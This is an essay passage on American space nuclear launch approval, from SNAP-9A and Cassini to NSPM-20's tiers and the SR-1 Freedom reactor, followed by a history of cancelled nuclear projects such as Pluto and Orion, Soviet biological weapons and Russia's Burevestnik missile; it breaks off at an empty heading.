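Buenconsejo, Lal and colleagues (2019), in *Launch Approval Processes for the Space Nuclear Power and Propulsion Enterprise*, a study for the White House science office, compare the radioactivity of a generator and an unused reactor at launch. The generator used on recent Mars rovers contains about 60,000 curies of plutonium (a curie is 37 billion decays per second), while the 30 kilograms of fresh uranium in a small reactor contain 3 or 4. Once the reactor has run, it is more radioactive than the generator, and a crash might start a self-sustaining chain reaction even in an unused one. Plutonium-238, the generator's fuel,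 is most dangerous in the lungs, where about a billionth of a gram exceeds a nuclear worker's annual dose limit. The danger from a generator accident therefore depends mainly on whether the fuel turns to fine dust.

### SNAP-9A and the end of burn-up

On 21 April 1964 a rocket failed to put an American navigation satellite into orbit. The satellite's generator, SNAP-9A, carried about a kilogram of plutonium-238 (17,000 curies). The generator burned up high over the Indian Ocean, and the plutonium drifted through the stratosphere for years before settling, mostly in the Southern Hemisphere. The accident roughly tripled the amount of plutonium-238 that nuclear tests had left in the environment, although the tests had also scattered far more of other plutonium isotopes.

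The generator had behaved as its designers intended. They had reasoned that if the fuel burned up at high altitude, the air would dilute it until nobody received a significant dose. Each person's dose was tiny, but the method guaranteed a worldwide release whenever a satellite fell back from near orbit, and nobody could clean up the fuel afterwards.

American designers then switched to intact re-entry, building generators to keep their fuel sealed in through the fall and impact. Modern generators use ceramic fuel pellets that tend to break into pieces too large to inhale. Iridium surrounds each pellet, and layers of graphite surround the iridium. If these layers fail, people near the crash might receive a larger dose than SNAP-9A gave anyone, but in most accidents no fuel should escape.

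Two early accidents supported the change. In May 1968 a safety officer destroyed a rocket carrying the Nimbus B weather satellite, and divers recovered its generators intact from the seabed off California. In April 1970 Apollo 13's lunar module brought its plutonium back to Earth. The fuel cask sank in the deep Pacific, and monitoring found no release.

### The flight of SNAP-10A

The only reactor the United States has flown, SNAP-10A, went into orbit on 3 April 1965. It produced more than 600 watts of electricity for 43 days, until an electrical fault in the spacecraft shut it down. The nuclear rockets of the same decade ran only on the ground.

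Its builder, Atomics International, first had to convince the AEC's reactor safeguards committee that the launch would not pose a serious threat. According to Buenconsejo and colleagues, the committee planned to apply the standard for civilian power stations, but it met in private and left out the public review. A joint committee of the Air Force and the AEC then gave final approval. The supporting studies covered what would happen if the reactor fell into water, struck the ground or broke up on re-entry.

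The simplest precaution, and probably the most effective, was to start SNAP-10A only after it had reached an orbit that should last for thousands of years, long enough for most of its fission products to decay.

### Kosmos 954 falls on Canada

The Soviet Union could not use such a high orbit for most of its reactors, because they powered radar satellites that had to fly low to detect ships. The satellites used reactors because large solar panels would have caused drag in the thin air at that height. At the end of each mission, a small rocket was supposed to lift the reactor into a higher orbit for storage.

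That step failed on Kosmos 954, and on 24 January 1978 the satellite broke up over Canada's Northwest Territories, scattering debris along a track about 600 kilometres long. Canadian and American teams searched for months but recovered only a small fraction of the fuel. Some fragments were radioactive enough to kill a person who stayed beside them for several hours. The region was nearly empty, and nobody is known to have died.

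The search and clean-up cost Canada almost C$14 million. Canada billed the Soviet Union for C$6.04 million, leaving out salaries and other costs it would have paid anyway. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without accepting liability. Canada recovered about half its claim and a little over a fifth of its costs, even though a 1972 treaty made the launching country liable for damage on the ground whether or not it had been careless.

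Soviet engineers responded by making later satellites eject the reactor core so that it would burn up. When Kosmos 1402 failed in 1983, its core burned up over the South Atlantic. American designers had given up this approach after SNAP-9A, but it was easier to defend for a used reactor, because an intact core could give a lethal dose to anyone who found it.

Canada also pressed for international rules, and in 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted non-binding principles. They call for a safety assessment before launch and for reactors to start only once they have reached their operating orbit or an interplanetary path.

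### A temporary panel and a presidential decision

President Carter created the older American approval process with directive PD/NSC-25, dated 14 December 1977, six weeks before Kosmos 954 crashed, so it was not a reaction to that accident. The White House had been involved since 1961, when President Kennedy, concerned about how other countries would react, reserved to himself the first announcement of any launch involving nuclear power. The White House's role came from these diplomatic concerns, while accidents mostly changed the designs and what the reviewers examined.

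The government assembled a new Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel for each mission above a low threshold of radioactivity. NASA, the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the Environmental Protection Agency each supplied a coordinator, and the NRC supplied an adviser. Five or six working groups helped the panel check the Energy Department's safety analysis and run its own. The panel could only advise. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) made the decision or passed it to the president.

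Buenconsejo and colleagues averaged the time taken over five missions and estimated the cost for one like the Curiosity rover, launched in 2011.

| Step | Led by | Average time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | NASA | 1.92 years | $3.4 million |
| Safety analysis | Energy Department | 2.75 years | $21.7 million |
| Panel's review | Interagency panel | 3.92 years | At least $7 million |
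| White House decision | OSTP | 0.5 years | No estimate |
| Emergency planning | NASA, Defense Department | 3 years | $8.2 million |
| Whole process | | 6.17 years | $40.3 million |

The steps overlapped, so the total time was less than the sum of their durations. The money was a small part of the rover's total cost of about $2.5 billion, but the delay and uncertainty put mission planners off. Some experts consulted for the study said that planners would turn down even a free generator.

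The process also made little distinction between large and small hazards. A heater containing two grams of plutonium went through much the same review as a generator containing more than three kilograms. Nobody had defined how much analysis was enough, so the work tended to continue until the money ran out. The White House then had little time to study the results.

OSTP never refused a launch. That might mean its approval was a formality, as Buenconsejo and colleagues conclude, or that reviewers had already dealt with the problems. Buenconsejo and colleagues also give some evidence for the second explanation. In January 1997 a Delta II rocket with no nuclear cargo exploded and showered its launch site with burning solid fuel. The panel and other reviewers realised they had no data on what such a fire would do to a generator. Engineers ran new tests, and later missions used the results.

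### Cassini

The most disputed approval was for Cassini, NASA's mission to Saturn, which carried about 33 kilograms of plutonium dioxide in three generators. Its rocket was not powerful enough to send it directly to Saturn, so it had to gain speed by flying past Venus twice, then Earth, then Jupiter. Opponents worried about an explosion at launch, and even more about the Earth flyby in 1999, when a navigation error might send the spacecraft into the atmosphere.

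NASA put the chance of a plutonium release at about 1 in 1,400 early in the launch and 1 in 476 later on, and expected well under one death from either. It put the chance of an accidental re-entry during the Earth flyby at less than 1 in a million. In 1995 it estimated that such a re-entry would cause about 2,280 cancer deaths over 50 years, and in 1997 it cut the figure to 120. Multiplied by the probability of re-entry, the older figure gives at most 0.002 expected deaths and the newer one about 0.0001. The 19-fold revision shows how much the estimate depended on assumptions about how the fuel would break up.

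Critics, including the physicist Michio Kaku, argued that NASA had greatly understated how many people could die. Hundreds of people demonstrated at Cape Canaveral, and opponents sued, as others had over the Galileo and Ulysses missions. A federal court refused to stop the launch. OSTP's director approved it on 3 October 1997, and Cassini took off twelve days later. It passed about 1,170 kilometres above the Earth in August 1999 and orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017.

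The critics were right that navigation could fail. Five weeks after the flyby, the same NASA laboratory lost a Mars spacecraft because software had mixed up imperial and metric units. But that spacecraft arrived only about 170 kilometres too low, and an error of that size would have left Cassini about a thousand kilometres above the Earth. As with the weapon accidents that caused no nuclear explosion, Cassini's safe passage does little to confirm the official odds.

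The dispute had two lasting effects. After the panel's comments, the Energy Department committed to making the generator's fuel modules better able to withstand re-entry, and later missions used a stronger version. The lawsuits also led NASA to finish its environmental reviews earlier, so that a court case would be less likely to delay a launch. As a result, the public now comments on a preliminary analysis, often before NASA has chosen the rocket.

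### The 2019 memorandum

On 20 August 2019 President Trump replaced this process with National Security Presidential Memorandum 20 (NSPM-20), *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*. It sets safety guidelines for each mission that limit the chance of an accident exposing any member of the public to a given radiation dose.

| Largest dose to any member of the public | Highest chance per mission |
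|---|---|
| 0.025 to 5 rem | 1 in 100 |
| 5 to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 |

The lowest dose in the table is about 7 per cent of what an average American receives in a year from natural and medical sources.

Unlike Walske's accident limit for weapons, these limits take account of how often accidents happen. If one rocket in 50 fails, a mission meets the strictest limit only if no more than one failure in 2,000 would give somebody over 25 rem:

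1/50 × 1/2,000 = 1/100,000.

The limits do not depend on how many people receive the dose. An accident that gave 30 rem to one person would count the same as one that gave 30 rem to 10,000 people, although by the NRC's coefficient the first would cause an expected 0.012 cancer deaths and the second about 120. The safety report must estimate how many people might receive more than 5 rem, so the deciding official will see the difference, but no rule specifies how much weight to give it. The limits are also only guidelines, which planners should "seek to ensure" they meet.

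A separate set of tests sorts missions into three tiers, which determine who reviews and authorises a government launch.

| Tier | What puts a mission there | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive sources of up to 100,000 times the A2 value | Head of the sponsoring agency |
| II | Larger sources; or a chance of at least 1 in a million of a 5 to 25 rem dose; or a reactor using low-enriched uranium | Head of the sponsoring agency, after outside review |
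| III | A chance of at least 1 in a million of a dose above 25 rem; or a reactor using any other nuclear fuel | The president, or OSTP's director for civilian missions, after outside review |

The A2 value is a quantity of radioactivity that the International Atomic Energy Agency sets for each isotope in its transport rules. Low-enriched uranium contains less than 20 per cent uranium-235. Reactors with more highly enriched fuel go straight to Tier III, whatever their accident risk, because somebody might divert the fuel to make a bomb. The Secretary of Transportation licenses commercial launches in all three tiers.

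### Two invented missions

Suppose NASA plans a lunar lander with 40 small heaters, each containing two grams of plutonium-238. The A2 value for that isotope is 0.001 terabecquerels, or about 1.6 milligrams. The lander's inventory is therefore

(40 × 2 g) ÷ 0.0016 g = 50,000 times the A2 value.

That is half the Tier I limit. If the safety analysis also finds a 1 in 5 million chance of giving somebody 5 to 25 rem, and a smaller chance of anything worse, the lander stays in Tier I and NASA's administrator can authorise it without outside review. If the chance of a 5 to 25 rem dose were 1 in 500,000, the lander would move to Tier II. Adding a rover's generator would have the same effect, because its 3.5 kilograms of plutonium are about 2.2 million times the A2 value. (Buenconsejo and colleagues give multiples five or six times higher, apparently from an older table of A2 values.)

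Suppose NASA plans a cargo ship whose reactor uses uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent. The fuel alone puts the mission in Tier II. Analysts then estimate a 1 in 400,000 chance that a launch accident makes the reactor critical near people and exposes somebody to more than 25 rem of radiation. This is a quarter of the safety guideline's limit of 1 in 100,000, so the mission meets the guideline. But it is above the Tier III threshold of 1 in a million, so the mission moves to Tier III and needs White House approval. Fuel enriched to 93 per cent would have put the mission in Tier III whatever the probability.

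### From a panel to a board

NSPM-20 also replaced the temporary panels with a standing Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board, which NASA's administrator set up. The board adds members from the State and Transportation departments. It examines Tier II and Tier III missions, looks for gaps in the safety analysis and may recommend more work, but "is not tasked with repeating or conducting its own analysis".

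This should save time. A standing board can remember what it accepted on the last mission, and it begins work soon after a new mission's concept is ready, when changes are cheap. Agencies can also write one safety report for a power system and reuse it for later missions, analysing only what is new. The Energy Department had already tried this in 2017, when it told its laboratories to study only the differences between the upcoming Perseverance rover and Curiosity. The department also suspended some safety tests while it reviewed whether they were still relevant. In response, all five of the panel's coordinators, including NASA's, signed a memo that the government had not released by the time of the 2019 study.

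Buenconsejo and colleagues had listed a standing committee and less independent analysis among their options for reform. They found it unclear whether the old process's extra time and money made launches safer. Their evidence came largely from people who had to work with the process, since 52 of the 56 interviewees they list worked in government, industry, national laboratories or universities. These interviewees were well placed to identify duplication, but many also had reason to want faster approval.

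Some of the duplication was useful. A second team that runs its own calculation can find errors in the first team's result, whereas a reviewer who reads the first calculation is more likely to notice omissions than errors. The board could still have spotted the lack of data on solid-fuel fires in 1997, though it would be less likely to catch a plausible but mistaken estimate of how much fuel a fire would release.

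The board is also less independent of the people it reviews. In Tier II it reports to the head of the agency that wants to launch, who must consider its findings but may reject them. The same official can restrict members' participation to protect national security. Rickover also judged his own reactors, but he expected to answer for them for decades, while a NASA administrator usually leaves within a few years. The board cannot halt a launch, whereas any of three offices in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme could halt a certification.

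### SR-1 Freedom

The first American reactor launch since 1965 will test these arrangements. On 24 March 2026 NASA announced that it would send a reactor-powered spacecraft, Space Reactor-1 Freedom, to Mars in December 2028 (Nuclear News, *NASA announces plan for space nuclear propulsion by 2028*, 2026). The reactor is to produce at least 20 kilowatts of electricity, about 30 times as much as SNAP-10A.

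Three weeks later, on 14 April, OSTP issued National Science and Technology Memorandum 3, or NSTM-3. It directs NASA to have a lunar reactor of this size ready for launch by 2030 and the Pentagon to pursue one in space by 2031. To meet these dates, it instructs agencies to look for "efficiencies and early action" in safety analysis, environmental assessment and launch approval. Its examples are sharing environmental assessments between similar missions, reusing a reactor's safety analysis, and accepting analyses from other agencies. OSTP coordinates the initiative, and its director can also approve civilian launches in Tier III. This gives one office a stake in both the timetable and the safety decision, much as the AEC once had.

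NASA announced on 24 November 2026 that it had completed a major review of SR-1 and settled the main elements of its design. According to Jspace News' *SR-1 Freedom review settles a shorter reactor boom* (2026), better shielding will let the reactor sit closer to the rest of the spacecraft. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory won a $39.3 million contract for the cooling system. Engineers had not yet decided how much power the nuclear module would produce or how long the reactor would run.

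The reactor will start only after SR-1 has left Earth orbit, about 48 hours into the mission according to World Nuclear News' *NASA, DOE join forces for 'new era' of space technologies* (2026). In October, that report described the reactor as powering the journey to Mars. Under the plan published in November, the reactor runs for a first period and shuts down, solar panels take over for the cruise, and the reactor restarts at Mars. This makes the reactor more of an experiment and less essential to the trip.

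SR-1's fuel places it in Tier II. ANS's *NASA and Radiant selected to receive HALEU* reports that the Energy Department has conditionally allotted it uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. The mission would move to Tier III only if the safety analysis found at least a 1 in a million chance of giving somebody more than 25 rem. The choice of fuel departs from the UN principles of 1992, which call for highly enriched uranium in space reactors, though they do not clearly cover propulsion.

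The schedule leaves little room for review. NASA allowed about 33 months between the announcement and the launch. The Energy Department used to take that long on average for the safety analysis alone, and those earlier missions used generators with a long flight record. The journalist Jeff Foust reported that in June NASA officials told two National Academies boards about a streamlined way of managing the project. A trade newsletter, The Journal of Space Commerce, lists launch authorisation among the main risks to the launch date. If SR-1 misses this opportunity, it must wait about 26 months for the planets to line up again, so the agencies have a strong reason not to reopen a finished analysis late in 2028.

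A quicker review may still be reasonable. The reactor will not run until after it leaves the Earth, so the main question is whether a failed launch could make it critical, which engineers can study with calculations and ground tests. The remaining decisions about running time hardly affect that question. But nobody has flown this reactor before, so SR-1 cannot save much time by reusing an earlier safety report. SR-1 will have to produce a new report, which the lunar reactor may then reuse, and any mistake in it could affect both projects.

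The Energy Department leads both the reactor's design and the launch safety analysis, according to GovCIO Media's *NASA Expands Nuclear Workforce Strategies to Power Future Missions*. It also did both for the plutonium generators, but the panel ran its own analysis then. Now the review board, which includes NASA and Energy Department members, will only check the department's work. If SR-1 stays in Tier II, the final decision will rest with the administrator of NASA, which chose the launch date.

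## Cancelling a programme, and what rivals did next

Cancelling a programme ends its funding and disperses its staff, whereas after a refused launch the managers can correct the fault and apply again. Governments find cancellation easiest when the machine has failed, so cancelling one that worked needs more explanation. The American government, for example, cancelled Project Pluto, a plan for a nuclear-powered cruise missile, less than six weeks after its engine passed a full-power test.

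A country that cancels a hazardous programme must also consider what its rivals will do. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States gave up its own, and in 2025 Russia flew a nuclear-powered missile.

### The Pluto engine

A ramjet uses its own forward speed, rather than a compressor, to force air into the engine, where heat makes the air expand and rush out of the back. In Pluto, a direct-cycle reactor would have supplied the heat. Rocket boosters would have launched the missile, because the ramjet needed to be moving at about Mach 3, three times the speed of sound, to push enough air through the reactor. According to *The flying crowbar*, a magazine history of the project, the missile would have flown into the Soviet Union at treetop height and dropped several nuclear bombs on different targets.

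The Pluto missile carried no crew, which removed the nuclear aircraft's worst problem, the weight of its shielding. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964) put the aircraft's shielding at more than 100,000 pounds (45 tonnes), whereas the missile needed only a few thousand pounds to protect its electronics. The missile would also fly only once, for up to about 24 hours, so its designers didn't have to allow for repairs or a long life. At 2,300 miles an hour, it could have covered about 55,000 miles in that time, more than twice the distance around the Earth.

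The main difficulty was heat. Air would reach the reactor at about 1,000°F (540°C), so the reactor's walls had to be at 2,200°F (1,200°C) or more to add enough energy. Most metals were too weak at that temperature, and graphite, which nuclear rockets used, deteriorates in hot air. The engineers chose beryllium oxide, a ceramic that was brittle and let some fission products escape into the exhaust. According to the Nevada National Security Site, where the tests took place, the reactor contained 500,000 pencil-shaped fuel elements.

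The Livermore laboratory in California designed the reactor and called it Tory. The first version ran for a few seconds in May 1961. The version light enough to fly, Tory II-C, was less than five feet across and less than nine feet long. To imitate a Mach 3 wind on the ground, engineers stored a million pounds of compressed air in 25 miles of oil-well pipe. They blew about a ton of it per second through tanks of hot steel balls and into the reactor. On 22 May 1964 Tory II-C ran at full power for five minutes and produced 513 megawatts, equivalent to more than 35,000 pounds of thrust.

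That run used about 300 tons of air, some 60 per cent of the store, so a much longer one was impossible. The test showed that the reactor could heat the air as planned, but not whether the brittle core would survive a day of rough flight near the ground. Experts told Congress that the project could learn little more without flying.

### Who stopped it

The Defense Department wanted to continue the research without building the weapon. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought existing ballistic missiles would stay invulnerable for many years and that new strategic weapons were mostly unnecessary. But his research director, Harold Brown, supported spending about $20 million a year on studies and ground tests to continue developing the technology.

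Pluto's supporters in Congress lost patience with this. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had backed the project for years. It agreed with Theodore Merkle, who led the project at Livermore and had said in 1958, "It is just a question of do you want it or not?" In April 1964 the committee agreed to pay for the rest of the Tory II-C tests but not for a successor. It added that the project should end unless the government decided within a year to fly the missile.

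The House Appropriations Committee forced an earlier decision. The AEC had asked for $8 million for the coming year, and the Joint Committee had cut that to $6.5 million. On 11 June the Appropriations Committee cut it to $1 million, to be used only for mothballing the project. The committee treated the successful test as a reason to stop, since the test had shown that the engine worked and the military still had no requirement for it. Flight tests would have cost another $200 million to $500 million.

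The AEC and the Air Force cancelled Pluto on 1 July 1964. The Nevada site gives the total cost as $260 million, a quarter of what the nuclear aircraft had cost. The people who controlled the budget made the decision, with no role for technical authority, just before the project became much more expensive.

Representative Melvin Price, who had also fought for the nuclear aircraft, argued that the requirement already existed, whether or not the Air Force had stated it officially, because the Air Force told Congress every year that it wanted a fast, low-flying aircraft, manned or unmanned. Price was right about what the Air Force wanted, but McNamara's officials did not want a formal requirement that would commit the Defense Department to a particular weapon and its cost.

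### Weighing the reasons

The simplest explanation for Pluto's cancellation is that ballistic missiles already filled the same role. They could reach the Soviet Union in about 30 minutes, while Pluto would have needed more than two and a half hours to fly 6,000 miles. The Air Force was already deploying these missiles, and they avoided the hazards of a running reactor.

Air & Space Forces Magazine, which belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, argued the opposite just as the project ended. It calculated that 100 nuclear ramjets, costing less than $1 billion in total, would carry as much striking power as 60 Polaris submarines or 950 Minuteman missiles. It said the ramjets could be recalled after launch, that no existing defence could stop them, and that they would be a useful backup if the Soviet Union learned to shoot down ballistic missiles.

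The cost estimate is unreliable because nobody had built a complete missile. Comparing the weapons by payload also made Pluto look better than it was, since an enemy could destroy 100 large missiles on the ground more easily than 950 smaller ones in hardened silos. The insurance argument was better, because the Air Force did value a low-altitude route into the Soviet Union. The United States kept its bombers after it had ballistic missiles, and in the 1980s it deployed low-flying cruise missiles that burned ordinary fuel instead of using a reactor. These navigated by comparing the ground below with stored maps, a method that one of Pluto's contractors had developed.

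The danger to allies was a second reason. According to the Nevada site, Pluto would "deafen, flatten, and irradiate people along its flight path" before it dropped any bombs. The noise and shock wave of a large missile passing at Mach 3, perhaps 500 feet up, would certainly have been destructive. The radiation is harder to judge. In 1964 the project's supporters believed the escaping particles would be spread too thinly to hurt anyone. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A possible design for Burevestnik* (2026), a blog post on the Russian missile, also calls the nickname "Flying Chernobyl" an exaggeration for this type of engine, though it accepts that Tory's ceramic fuel would have eroded and leaked. A person under the flight path would have been within a kilometre of the unshielded reactor for about two seconds, limiting the direct dose from a single pass.

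In a nuclear war, all this would have been minor compared with the bombs. It mattered more in peacetime, when the government would have needed somewhere to test the missile. One plan was to fly it over the Pacific near Wake Island and then sink it in deep water. But if the guidance failed, the missile could have flown on for hours, and blowing it up would have scattered fresh fission products from its reactor.

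*Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, attributes the cancellation to unresolved environmental and safety concerns like these. Those concerns carry less weight in the record from 1964. The House Appropriations Committee cited the lack of a requirement, and the magazine's long account of the dispute treats flight testing as a question of money. Safety concerns probably contributed indirectly, by making the missile less attractive to potential sponsors.

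Some officials also thought Pluto too provocative, because the Soviet Union might copy it and the United States would have no defence. The worry was sensible, and Pluto's supporters strengthened it whenever they boasted that nothing could stop the missile. But it is not a convincing reason for the cancellation on its own, since the same government was deploying hundreds of ballistic missiles that the Soviet Union could not stop either.

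### NERVA and Orion

The NERVA nuclear rocket also passed its ground tests. Its reactor heated hydrogen and expelled it, producing nearly twice as much thrust as the best chemical engines for the same flow of propellant. In 1969 engineers in Nevada started and stopped one engine 28 times. But NERVA's main purpose was to take astronauts to Mars, which President Nixon did not want to pay for. NASA had also stopped building the Saturn V, the only rocket large enough to launch the engine. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, home of the laboratory that designed the reactors, protected the budget for years. He retired in January 1973, and the administration ended the programme the same month.

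Cancelling NERVA was not technological restraint, because nobody had decided that the United States should do without nuclear rockets, and it has tried several times since to build them. Lal and Myers (2025) estimate that the country has spent tens of billions of dollars on space nuclear systems that it never delivered, such as DRACO, a recently cancelled nuclear rocket. Idaho National Laboratory's *Weighing the Future* (2023) concludes that such programmes succeed only when a real mission and a maturing technology support each other. NERVA no longer met that condition once it lost its mission, even though it had the technology.

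Project Orion was a design for a spacecraft that would have thrown small nuclear bombs out behind it, one after another. The explosions would have pushed it forward by striking a heavy steel plate with shock absorbers. The physicists Ted Taylor and Freeman Dyson worked on it at the company General Atomic. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty was a response to weapons tests and their fallout, but it also made Orion illegal to test or fly.

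A determined sponsor might have sought an exception to the treaty, but the Air Force could not find a convincing military use for Orion, and NASA had committed itself to chemical rockets for the Moon. The money ran out in 1965. In *Science* that year, Dyson blamed Orion's end on the Defense Department, NASA, the treaty's promoters and the wider scientific community, although he had testified in favour of the treaty. Orion shows that a general rule can block a technology the rule's drafters were hardly thinking about. But the whole project had cost only about $10 million, so it does not show that such a rule would survive pressure from a powerful sponsor.

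### How common is restraint?

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of new technologies, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint is more common than people remember. Weapons that were built leave factories, veterans and museums, but an abandoned project may leave only a few secret files, so people form their view of history from the technologies that went ahead. They also tend to conclude that a weapon nobody built must have been impractical from the start.

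The history of nuclear weapons gives Maas some support. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and Argentina all explored or pursued a bomb and then stopped. In the early 1960s many officials expected dozens of countries to have nuclear weapons by now, but only nine have them.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has also looked for cases outside the military. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger examined geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Katja Grace, the group's founder, gives a longer list that includes human cloning and the genetic experiments that biologists suspended in the 1970s while they worked out safety rules.

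The usual objection is that governments gave up these technologies because they did not need them. If so, the cases are weak evidence of what a government would do with a weapon it badly wanted. Pluto is a useful test because it had informed supporters and its engine worked, so engineering failure does not explain the cancellation. But McNamara already had ballistic missiles, which were faster and less troublesome, so he gave up only a modest military benefit. If those missiles had failed in the early 1960s, the government would probably have flown Pluto despite the radiation.

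The objection is therefore largely right about Pluto, but historians can find a substitute for almost any cancelled weapon, so it is more useful to ask how much the actor believed it was giving up at the time. By that measure, abandoning Orion and Pluto meant giving up little. Holding back challenge trials may have meant giving up a lot. Tens of thousands of people volunteered for them in 2020, but the first Covid challenge trial began only in 2021, when vaccines were already in use. This suggests that societies sometimes do refuse things of great value, and that they may be wrong to, since faster trials might have saved lives. However, no military rival was threatening to run the trials first.

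### After the United States gave up biological weapons

Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons in November 1969 is a better example of military restraint than Pluto. The Army had a working programme with stocks, laboratories and a production plant, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some ability to use the weapons. Nixon's advisers argued that the weapons were unpredictable and that the United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons instead. They also feared that poorer countries would learn from an American programme how to acquire a cheap means of mass killing. That last concern was a reason to stop even if the weapons worked well.

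In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows work for protective or peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It created a network of nominally civilian institutes called Biopreparat, which made secret work look like ordinary pharmaceutical research. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Soviet officials widely assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, suggested in 2000 that American intelligence had reinforced this belief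 by feeding the Soviet Union false reports of a secret American programme.

Outsiders found it very hard to establish whether the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. After the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States accused the Soviet Union of an accident at a weapons plant, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to end the American programme, thought for years that the Soviet explanation might be true. He and his colleagues could not visit the city until 1992. They traced the victims to a narrow strip downwind of the military site. By the time they visited, a senior Soviet scientist had defected to Britain, and President Yeltsin had admitted that the Soviet programme existed.

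Russia agreed that year to let American and British experts visit some of its laboratories. The visits stopped within a few years, and the experts never got into the main military sites. Negotiators spent most of the 1990s on an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of American companies and defensive research. The objection had some merit, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, but rejecting the draft left the treaty as hard to verify as before.

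The Soviet violation was a serious failure of the treaty, but it does not mean Nixon made a mistake. An American stockpile would not have protected anyone from a Soviet attack, and the United States still had its nuclear deterrent. It lacked good intelligence and better defences, and the convention allowed both. The Soviet Union gained no known military advantage and exposed its own citizens to accidents like the one at Sverdlovsk.

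### Russia's nuclear-powered missile

In March 2018 President Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik, or Storm Petrel. He presented it as a way round American missile defences and blamed the United States for leaving the treaty that had limited them. CSIS points out that in 2001 Putin had said the American withdrawal did not threaten Russia, because Russia could already overcome such defences.

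The early tests went badly. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reports at least 13 tests by 2019, two of them partly successful. One missile was lost at sea in 2017. On 8 August 2019 an explosion on a barge near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Two more people, reportedly military personnel, died later. Radiation rose briefly in nearby Severodvinsk.

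The Barents Observer's *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (2026) reports that the explosion happened shortly after a crew had lifted a reactor from the seabed. At the time, Rosatom spoke of a radioisotope power source. But Russia's weather service then reported traces of barium-139, a fission product with a half-life of about 83 minutes. A radioisotope source does not produce barium-139, and any already in the reactor would have decayed during its two years on the seabed, so a chain reaction had almost certainly taken place that day. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the reactor may have restarted as the crew raised it. If so, Nyonoksa resembles the Army and Soviet Navy accidents in which people handling a shut-down reactor made it critical.

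Russia moved the tests to Novaya Zemlya, a remote Arctic archipelago. General Valery Gerasimov said that a missile flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025 (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025, *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*). Norwegian military intelligence confirmed the test, though the distance and duration are Russian figures.

In June 2026 Hecla and his MIT colleague R. Scott Kemp published an analysis of how the missile probably works. WUSF's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026) describes the method. Hecla measured the missile in Russian videos by comparing it with objects of known size, such as a desk and a fire extinguisher. The War Zone's *Here Is How Russia’s Skyfall Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Actually Works* puts the missile's length at about 9.5 metres and its wingspan at 5.6 metres. From the shape, Hecla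 and Kemp calculated how fast the missile must fly to stay up and how much thrust it needs, then looked for a reactor that would fit inside.

Hecla and Kemp estimated a speed of about 575 miles an hour. Gerasimov's figures, 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours, give about 580 miles (933 kilometres) an hour. The agreement is encouraging, though the official figures were already public when they published. At that speed a ramjet like Pluto's would work poorly, and an indirect cycle would add too much weight. They therefore think it "almost certain" that the missile uses a direct cycle, most likely with a turbojet, as General Electric's engines did in Idaho. If they are right, the October flight was the first by any aircraft on nuclear power.

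| | Pluto | Burevestnik |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Ramjet | Probably a turbojet |
| Path of the air | Through the reactor | Probably through the reactor |
| Speed | About Mach 3 | About Mach 0.75 |
| Longest reported test | Five minutes at full power, on the ground | About 15 hours in flight |
| Outcome | Cancelled in 1964 | Not yet in service when last reported |

Hecla calculates that the exhaust would contain large amounts of radioactive argon, krypton and carbon. Hot compressed air may also corrode the core during a long flight and carry away more dangerous material. Yet The Barents Observer's *No radiation measured in Norway after Putin's Burevestnik missile allegedly flew* reports that Norwegian monitors found nothing after the October test.

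That result is weak evidence that the missile is clean. The main radioactive form of argon loses half its radioactivity every 1.8 hours. The test site is about 850 kilometres from Norway, so a wind of 36 kilometres an hour would take nearly 24 hours to carry the gas there. By then the radioactivity would have halved 13 times, to about one part in 8,000, and the gas would also have been diluted as it spread. Many monitoring stations also collect dust on filters, which gases pass through. The lack of a detection is better evidence against serious corrosion, because a badly damaged core would have released particles that those stations can detect, provided the wind was blowing towards them.

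Putin declared testing complete after the October flight and ordered work on bases for the missile. An expert quoted in The Insider's *Russia adopting the Burevestnik after just one test is a publicity stunt* considers the missile unreliable. Russia's later behaviour also suggests that testing was not over. In August 2026 both of its missile-tracking aircraft arrived at Novaya Zemlya, and support ships sailed to their usual test positions and back. Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian analyst, told The Insider that this looked like a rehearsal and that everything seemed ready for flights. By early December no public report of another flight had appeared.

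### Did Russia gain an advantage worth matching?

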